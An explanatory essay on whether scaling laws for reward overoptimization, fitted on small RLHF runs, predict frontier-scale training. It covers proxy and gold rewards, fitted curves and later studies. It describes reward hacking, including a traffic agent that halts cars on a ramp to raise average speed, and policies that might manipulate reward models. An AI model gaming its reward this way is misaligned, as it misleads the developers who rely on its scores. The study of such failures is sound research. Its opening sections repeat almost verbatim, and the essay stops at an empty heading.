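# Testing whether reward overoptimization scaling laws hold at frontier scale

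## Proxy reward, gold reward and the fitted curves

Reward overoptimization is a training failure in which an AI model's score on a stand-in for quality keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to too much optimization pressure on the score. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Since 2022, researchers have had formulas for this pattern in small experiments. Developers now run this kind of training at a far larger scale, and nobody has publicly shown that formulas fitted to small runs predict the results of the largest ones.

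### Training against a stand-in

The formulas come from work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. In the first, developers train a language model to follow instructions. In the second, they collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Under the standard assumption, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores, so only differences between scores matter.

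In the last step, the first model, now called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

This loop maximizes a proxy reward. In RLHF, the reward model predicts, with some error, the choices of paid labellers in a controlled setting, and those labellers in turn stand in for the eventual users. Many recent training runs replace this kind of reward model with an automatic test or an AI grader. Their scores are also proxies, since a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

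As training continues, proxy reward and true quality at first rise together. Proxy reward then keeps climbing, while quality rises more slowly, peaks and declines. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but higher proxy reward no longer means better quality. Common symptoms include long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a particular reward model's score.

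### The 2022 experiment

Plotting the quality line requires measuring true quality at many points along a run, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this expense by replacing the humans with a single reward model of 6 billion parameters. The paper treats this model's score, the gold reward, as true quality and never trains a policy against it.

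The gold model then replaced the human labellers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred in each pair of answers to the same prompt. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation. On the rest they trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after dropping two smaller models whose accuracy was close to chance. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family in most experiments and a 6-billion-parameter one in a comparison of policy sizes. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

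The design makes the gold curve easy to measure at any point, but it captures only the gap between a proxy and its labeller, not the gap between a labeller and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy could track a gold model differently from how it would track a person.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" applied optimization pressure in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. The second was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any weights. Raising n increases the pressure.

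To put pressure on a common scale they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Take many answers from the optimized policy. For each, take the natural logarithm of its probability under that policy and subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. The average difference is the KL divergence, in nats. If the optimized policy's typical answer was a thousand times less likely before training, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n no sampling is necessary, because a formula gives the value:

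KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL grows slowly with the number of samples per prompt, from 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples to only 10 at 60,000. The fitted curves use its square root, d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance: doubling a small change to the policy roughly quadruples it.

### The two curves and their peaks

For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

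R = d(α − β log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial, and the best-of-n form, which they settled on with data up to n = 1,000, went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d when d is near zero, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. In the reinforcement learning curve, α is instead the gold reward at d = 1, since log 1 = 0, and β again sets how quickly the gain shrinks. This curve's slope at d = 0 is infinite, which cannot be right, and the researchers say the form probably fails there. A version with log(1 + d) has a finite slope at that point but extrapolated substantially worse.

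A simple model of noise helps to explain why the curves need two coefficients. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score c then has an expected gold score of c × V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the gold scores and W is the variance of the noise. If the variances are equal, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. This noise makes the gold line shallower than the proxy line, which lowers α, but it never makes the gold line turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to a different mechanism. Optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length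 well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect this drift to account for most of β, but this is an interpretation of the fits that they did not test by isolating the two mechanisms.

The peak lies where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, dR/dd = α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives α/2β as the maximum score. By the paper's own formula that is the location of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, dR/dd = α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

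d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting log d* into the curve reduces the bracket to α − β(α/β − 1) = β, so the peak height is βd*. The KL divergence at the peak is d*² in both cases.

As an invented example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Reaching that peak takes just under 150 samples per prompt, and drawing more makes the answers worse.

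### What "scale" refers to

A frontier run differs from the 2022 experiments in several respects at once, and the evidence on each is uneven.

There is very little evidence on the effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues compared two policies. The larger one, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If this held generally, the peak would be easier to predict because its location would hardly depend on policy size, but two sizes only a factor of five apart cannot establish a trend.

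Reward model size is the best-studied variable. Across a thousandfold range of sizes, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size, so only β has to be predicted.

The 2022 results were less clear for the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. More data helped above that point, but α and β followed no clean trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n up to 8,192. The peak gold reward fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels are free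 of noise. The data favour the square root for the two larger proxies, but a plain logarithm fits equally well for the smallest, so I would not rely on the square root there.

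## Proxy reward, gold reward and the fitted curves

Reward overoptimization occurs when developers train an AI model to raise a score that stands in for quality, and the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to too much optimization pressure on the score. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Since 2022, researchers have had formulas that describe this pattern in small experiments. Developers now run such training at a far larger scale, and nobody has publicly shown that formulas fitted to small runs predict the largest ones.

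### Training against a stand-in

The formulas come from work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. In the first, developers train a language model to follow instructions. In the second, they collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a score. Under the standard assumption, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so only the difference between the scores matters.

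In the last step, the first model, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

The score that this loop maximizes is a proxy reward. In RLHF, the reward model stands in for labellers, whose choices it predicts with some error, and the labellers, who work in a controlled setting, stand in for the eventual users. Many recent training runs instead use an automatic test or an AI grader, whose scores are also proxies. For example, a program can pass every test its developers wrote and still be wrong.

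As training continues, proxy reward and true quality at first rise together. Proxy reward keeps climbing, while quality climbs more slowly, peaks and then falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but higher proxy reward no longer brings higher quality. Common symptoms are long, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a particular reward model's score.

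### The 2022 experiment

Drawing the quality line requires measuring true quality at many points along a run, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this expense by replacing the humans with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its score as the true quality. This score is the gold reward, and no policy trains against it.

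The researchers then used the gold model in place of labellers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, with no label noise. They produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, held back 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two even smaller models whose accuracy was close to chance. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model of the GPT-3 family in most experiments, with a 6-billion-parameter one for comparison. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

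The design makes the gold curve easy to measure at any point, but it captures only the gap between a proxy and its labeller, not the gap between the labeller and what people want. Gao and colleagues also point out that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy could track a gold model differently from how it would track a person's judgments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, and raising n increases the optimization pressure.

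To measure how far each method had moved the policy they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Take many answers from the optimized policy. For each, take the natural logarithm of its probability under that policy and subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy. The average difference is the KL divergence, in nats. If the optimized policy's typical answer was a thousand times less likely before training, the divergence is about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n a formula gives the value directly:

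KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL grows slowly with the number of samples per prompt. A thousand samples correspond to 5.9 nats, and 60,000 to only 10. KL behaves like a squared distance because doubling a small change to the policy roughly quadruples it. The fitted curves therefore use its square root, d = √KL.

### The two curves and their peaks

For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

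and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial, and the best-of-n form, which they settled on with data up to n = 1,000, went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d near d = 0, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so α can't be its initial slope. The researchers concede that the form probably fails there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. In the log d curve, α is the gold reward at d = 1, since log 1 = 0, and β again sets how quickly the gain per unit of d shrinks.

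A simple model of noise helps explain why the curves need two coefficients. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score c then has an expected gold score of c × V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the gold scores and W is the variance of the noise. If the variances are equal, the expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. This noise makes the gold line shallower than the proxy line, which lowers α, but it never makes the gold line turn down.

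Gao and colleagues explain the downturn by a different mechanism. Optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the proxy reward tracks the gold reward less closely on such answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. They expect this drift to account for most of β, but that is an interpretation of the fits, as they ran no experiment that separates the two mechanisms.

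The peak lies where the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, dR/dd = α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

(A figure caption in the 2022 paper gives α/2β as the maximum score. By the paper's own formula that is the location of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, dR/dd = α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting log d* back into the curve reduces the bracket to α − β(α/β − 1) = β, so the peak height is βd*. The KL divergence at the peak is d*² in both cases.

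Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward under best-of-n sampling then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a height of one standard deviation. Reaching that peak takes just under 150 samples per prompt, and drawing more lowers the gold reward.

### What "scale" refers to

A frontier run differs from the 2022 experiments in several respects at once, and the evidence on each is uneven.

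There is very little evidence on policy size, because only two sizes were compared, a factor of five apart, and that is too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. If that held generally, the peak would be easier to predict, since policy size would hardly affect its location.

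The effect of reward model size has been studied best. Over a thousandfold range of sizes, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as reward models grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, so only β has to be predicted.

In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. More preference data helped above that level, but α and β followed no comparably clean trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests the effect of data again, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n up to 8,192. The height of the gold peak fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels are free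 of noise. A plain logarithm fits about equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fits better for the two larger ones. The peak grows slowly under either fit. Over the full range, a 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises by 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper bound for an idealized problem in which gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No policy can gain more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the bound rises in proportion to d, the square root of K, much as the 2022 curves do at the start. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information for further divergence to raise the bound. Their experiments select or reweight answers that a fixed policy has already written, so the result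 has not yet been tested on a policy that changes during training.

Training steps, compute and KL divergence are easy to confuse. In the 2022 reinforcement learning runs, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, at least without a KL penalty, so d was roughly proportional to steps. Compute tracks steps less closely, because larger batches and longer answers use more compute without adding a step. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the two methods.

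The 2022 policies are small by current standards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. Their own longest run also took 100,000 GPU-hours, on newer chips, and lasted 7,400 steps. The curve they fitted to it relates compute to the pass rate on held-out problems, not KL to gold reward.

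Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, published in October 2026, gives newer and more detailed figures. Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million. That model has 1.02 trillion parameters, 170 times as many as the largest policy of 2022, though only 42 billion are active for any one token. Each training step covers 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, which makes about 25,000 attempts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. The research group Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in its cost estimates. At those prices, $2.6 million buys very roughly 0.9 to 1.7 million GPU-hours, nine to seventeen times the DeepSeek figure.

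The growth seems likely to continue. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that can use hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single attempt, and announces a successor with ten times the total compute. Cursor reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of the open model it started from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, although this conclusion is itself extrapolated from a fitted law.

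The type of proxy has also changed. On some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies a pass-or-fail test result by two quality scores from an AI grader. The 2022 formulas describe optimization against a single learned reward model, so testing them on a run like Xiaomi's would extend them to both a larger scale and a different type of proxy.

### Form, coefficients and peak

A formula transfers if it correctly predicts a larger target run after researchers fit it only to small reference runs. This definition has weaker and stronger versions.

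In the weakest test, researchers refit α and β to the target run and check whether the curve still has the right shape. A run can fail this test because some features of the curve are the same for any choice of the two coefficients. The gold gain always returns to zero at exactly twice the peak distance in the best-of-n form, and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance in the reinforcement learning form. Neither form would fit a gold reward that climbed smoothly and then collapsed within a few steps, or one that levelled off and stayed flat.

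Predictable coefficients are a stronger requirement, because α and β for the target run must be estimated from trends across the reference runs before the target run begins. Each variable that differs between the reference runs and the target run needs its own trend, and the 2022 experiments give a clean trend only for reward model size. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from their results.

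A developer deciding when to stop a run needs to know the peak's location and height to within a stated tolerance. In reinforcement learning this is harder than predicting the coefficients, because the location depends exponentially on α/β. Suppose a forecast uses α = 1 and β = 0.4, again invented values. The predicted peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a height of 1.8. If the true β is 0.36, which is 10% lower, the actual peak is at 35 nats, with a height of 2.1. The forecast could therefore be within a fifth of the right height, yet a developer who relied on it would stop at little more than half the right divergence. The same error in β for best-of-n would shift the peak from 4 nats to 4.9. A peak may also be predictable even when the whole curve is not. Aouad and colleagues fitted peak heights directly to the amount of preference data, without using α or β.

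## The case that small-run fits carry over to large runs

Developers already use small runs to forecast pre-training, the stage where a model learns to predict text, because performance improves smoothly as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues set out to make reinforcement learning more predictable in the same way. Similar regularities support the view that the overoptimization formulas will transfer. The best-of-n formula correctly predicted data that nobody had yet collected. Its coefficients change smoothly with reward model size, and the peak hardly moves with policy size. Other groups have since found the same rise and fall with different models and training methods. If all this holds at larger scale, a developer can measure α and β in a few small runs, extend the trends, and estimate where a large run will peak.

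The strength of each result as evidence depends mostly on how far the predicted data lay beyond the fitted data.

### The prediction for 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues had already fixed the best-of-n formula when they increased sampling from 1,000 to 60,000 samples per prompt. The new gold scores matched a curve fitted only to the earlier ones. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because a formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit most smooth curves that rise and then fall, but the new scores could have missed the curve.

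The extrapolation covers a 60-fold increase in samples but only a 1.3-fold increase in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which the formula uses. The KL divergence rises from 5.9 to 10 nats, so d rises from 2.43 to 3.16. Best-of-n experiments cannot go much further, because doubling d from its value at 1,000 samples would take about 50 billion samples per prompt. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, estimate that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes about 700 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. At that rate, doubling d for the same number of prompts would take nearly 3 billion GPU-hours.

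The experiment also increased only the optimization pressure, not the size of the policy or the reward models. The result is therefore evidence about whether a curve keeps its shape under more pressure, but it doesn't show whether anyone can predict the coefficients for a larger model.

Frontier runs use reinforcement learning, where the evidence is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning curve to the low-divergence part of each run, and it matched the rest well. But they had chosen the log d form by experimenting on the same runs, and they rejected the log(1 + d) version because it extrapolated badly. Since they chose the formula partly because it extrapolated well, the good match is not an independent test. They claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

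Proxy reward was harder to predict than gold reward. For both methods, fits to low-divergence data consistently underestimated proxy reward at higher divergence. This matters because proxy reward is the one a developer sees throughout a real run. Even with an accurate forecast of gold reward, the developer would not know how large a gap between the two rewards to expect, and a proxy reward above its forecast would not necessarily indicate a problem.

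### Trends in the coefficients

Predicting a run with a larger reward model requires extrapolating the fitted coefficients as well as the curve. The 2022 trends are encouraging because, in reinforcement learning, β is the only coefficient that changes with reward model size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1, that β = 0.40 for a reward model of 3 billion parameters, and that β falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in size. The predicted peak then moves from 20 nats at 3 billion parameters to 41 nats at 30 billion and 106 nats at 300 billion. At that rate, β reaches 0 after eight tenfold increases, and a curve with β = 0 never turns down. If very large reward models remain imperfect, the decline in β has to slow at some point, and the 2022 data don't show where. The forecasts also become more sensitive to errors in β as the reward model grows. A 10% error that moves a peak from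 20 nats to 35 would move one from 106 nats to 223.

The experiment's design also limits how large the proxy can be. The largest proxy was already half the size of the gold model. A much larger one would be bigger than the model it is supposed to imitate, so extending the trend requires a larger gold model too.

The finding on policy size may be the most useful one to a frontier developer, given how much policies have grown. The two policies peaked at nearly the same divergence when trained against a 12-million-parameter reward model, and a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter one gave similar results. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy faster. They suggest that RLHF mostly reweights answers the starting policy could already give, in which case extra size only provides a better starting point. However, the larger policy moved less far from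 its start in the same number of training steps, so a stopping rule based on the smaller policy's step count would stop it too early.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In the 2022 runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged, regardless of the penalty. The penalty only stopped the run earlier on the same curve. If this held generally, runs with different penalties could share one fit, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

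They also derived a formula for runs in which developers periodically retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons. If k reward models in turn each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout, the total gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then lies k times as far away in d and is k times as high. The derivation assumes that distances add across stages and that the formula holds for very short stages. The 2022 experiments tested neither assumption.

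Gao and colleagues do not think any of the models in these experiments could actively manipulate its reward model, and they say the scaling laws may break down once models can. Results from two policies without this ability are therefore poor evidence about a policy that has it.

### The same shape in other experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some datasets they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. Gold reward rose and then fell much as it had in 2022. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models or to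 noise-free labels, but the reproduction was qualitative and did not test whether coefficients from one model size predict results at another.

The same experiments show how much the curve depends on the training recipe. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. Under best-of-n sampling, the downturn disappeared over the whole range they tested. Under PPO, it disappeared once they added a small KL penalty. A developer who changes how the reward is computed therefore can't reuse the old α and β. Reference runs are informative only if they share the target run's recipe.

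Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later extended the formula to direct alignment methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. These methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods, at seven strengths of KL constraint, on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their gold measure was win rate, the share of a model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

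Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The rise and fall therefore also occurs with a different training method and a different judge. However, the researchers fit these curves to finished runs and did not use them to predict larger ones.

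The 2024 results on policy size look quite different from those of 2022. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its start and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with one of the three methods. The two findings may still be compatible, because in direct alignment the policy is also an implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, which, going by the 2022 trend in β, should reduce overoptimization. The experiment can't separate the effects of policy size and reward model size, so the claim that policy size hardly matters still rests on the original pair of policies.

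### A bound from theory

Extrapolating a fitted formula beyond its data is safer when a theory explains why the formula holds. Aouad and colleagues published an upper bound in September 2026 that partly provides such a theory. It builds on the fact that the largest of m independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m).

With a divergence budget of K nats, a policy can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, for a gain of σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, so the data also limit the gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The lower limit applies, so the achievable gain is of order √min(log M, K). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are both large.

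The theory implies that the divergence budget should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. This rule does not include model size. If it is right, developers could apply it to a frontier policy without first fitting a trend across policy sizes.

In their experiments on the amount of preference data, Aouad and colleagues compared √(log M) with three other functions of M, fitting each to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies per setting. The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy were:

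| Function of M | R², noise-free labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The slow, logarithmic kind of growth is clear. It persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels, when the proxies had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a scheme that reweights a fixed pool of answers by proxy score. For the smallest proxy, though, √(log M) and log M fit equally well, and their extrapolations to much larger datasets differ.

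Each fit uses all ten points, so none of them tests whether the curve predicts results on a larger dataset. The theory is also further from a real run than the close fits suggest. It assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but they were skewed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. Its upper bound on gold reward levels off and never falls, so it gives no estimate of how fast quality drops past the peak. They leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

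### Reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest published test of extrapolation in reinforcement learning for language models is ScaleRL, the training recipe that Khatri and colleagues published in October 2025. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, much of it on comparing recipes, and described each run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

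Here C is compute, R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has been achieved, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

The researchers fitted this curve to the early part of a run, extended it, and then kept training to see whether the run followed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained on to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and trained on to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the extended curve, as did shorter runs with larger batches, longer answers, and a mixture of mathematics and code. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable even with large amounts of compute.

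The extrapolations extend compute by a factor of 2 for the first model and 2.8 for the second, and both cover the flat end of the curve. Under the published coefficients for the 8-billion-parameter run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run was therefore expected to add at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, compared with the 2-point margin of error that Khatri and colleagues give for the ceiling A. Predicting where a run levels off is still an achievement, since a power law fitted to the same early data put the ceiling at 100%.

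Success also depended on the recipe. Several widely used alternatives became unstable as compute grew, one of them after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and instability typically set in once 10–15% of answers hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues conclude that stable recipes follow predictable curves. Such a forecast assumes that the run will stay stable, which can't be determined from the fitted curve.

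*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pre-training predicts its pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Extending small-run fits to large runs requires this kind of trend across models. However, most of the paper's runs stop before performance levels off, and only its 20-million-parameter models provided enough data to determine a full sigmoid curve.

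*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates performance much further, over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, though it studies single reinforcement learning agents rather than language models trained on human preferences. The average reward per episode was too uneven to extrapolate, so the study uses a version of Elo, the chess rating system, which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The extrapolation worked partly because the study found a measure that changes smoothly, and extrapolating gold reward may also depend on finding one.

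None of these compute curves measures the gap between proxy and gold reward. In ScaleRL, automatic checkers graded the training answers, and the same kind of checker graded answers to the 1,000 held-out problems, so the pass rate is the proxy reward on new prompts. An overoptimized policy keeps improving on that measure, so the curve could look the same whether or not quality had peaked. The formula also cannot show a peak, because it always rises when A is above R₀. For mathematics problems with a known final answer, the checker's grades are probably close to the truth, so the gap is probably small.

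One observation from the study does suggest a possible gap. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Those benchmarks are not a gold measure in the sense of the 2022 experiment, but the policy was at least not training against them.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and a second on mathematics with some coding added. They fitted sigmoid curves to benchmark scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The sigmoids fit the first 200 steps closely, though a straight line in log compute did almost as well. Beyond step 200, scores on mathematics benchmarks followed the forecasts, but forecasts for coding and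 planning were less reliable. The curves therefore worked best where the evaluation resembled the main training task. A forecast of overoptimization would have to work where the training reward diverges from what developers care about.

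## The case that small-run fits fail in large runs

A fitted curve can describe only the failures that occurred in the runs it was fitted to. If a large run fails in a way that no small run did, its gold reward can deviate from the curve at any point, even if the developer estimated α and β carefully.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues conjectured that policies able to manipulate the reward model might cause "phase changes" that break their trends, and they listed such manipulation as a subject for future work. Later evidence bears on whether reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward to earn it without doing the intended task, can appear abruptly, and whether a small run would give any warning.

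### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, paired each with a gold reward, and varied the agents' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more proxy reward and less gold reward. In four of those five, gold reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

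In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller policies merge the cars, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stop the cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway don't have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive. A curve fitted to the smaller policies would describe how well they merge, but it would not predict that a larger policy might not merge at all.

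Proxy and gold rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have had little reason to worry. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

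The networks were small and trained from scratch, and three of the four sudden drops came from the traffic simulations. A language model starts with broad knowledge and may change differently as it grows. Still, the experiment covers a far wider range of policy sizes than the factor of five tested in 2022, and its results contradict any general rule that policy size hardly matters.

### Exploits too rare for a small run

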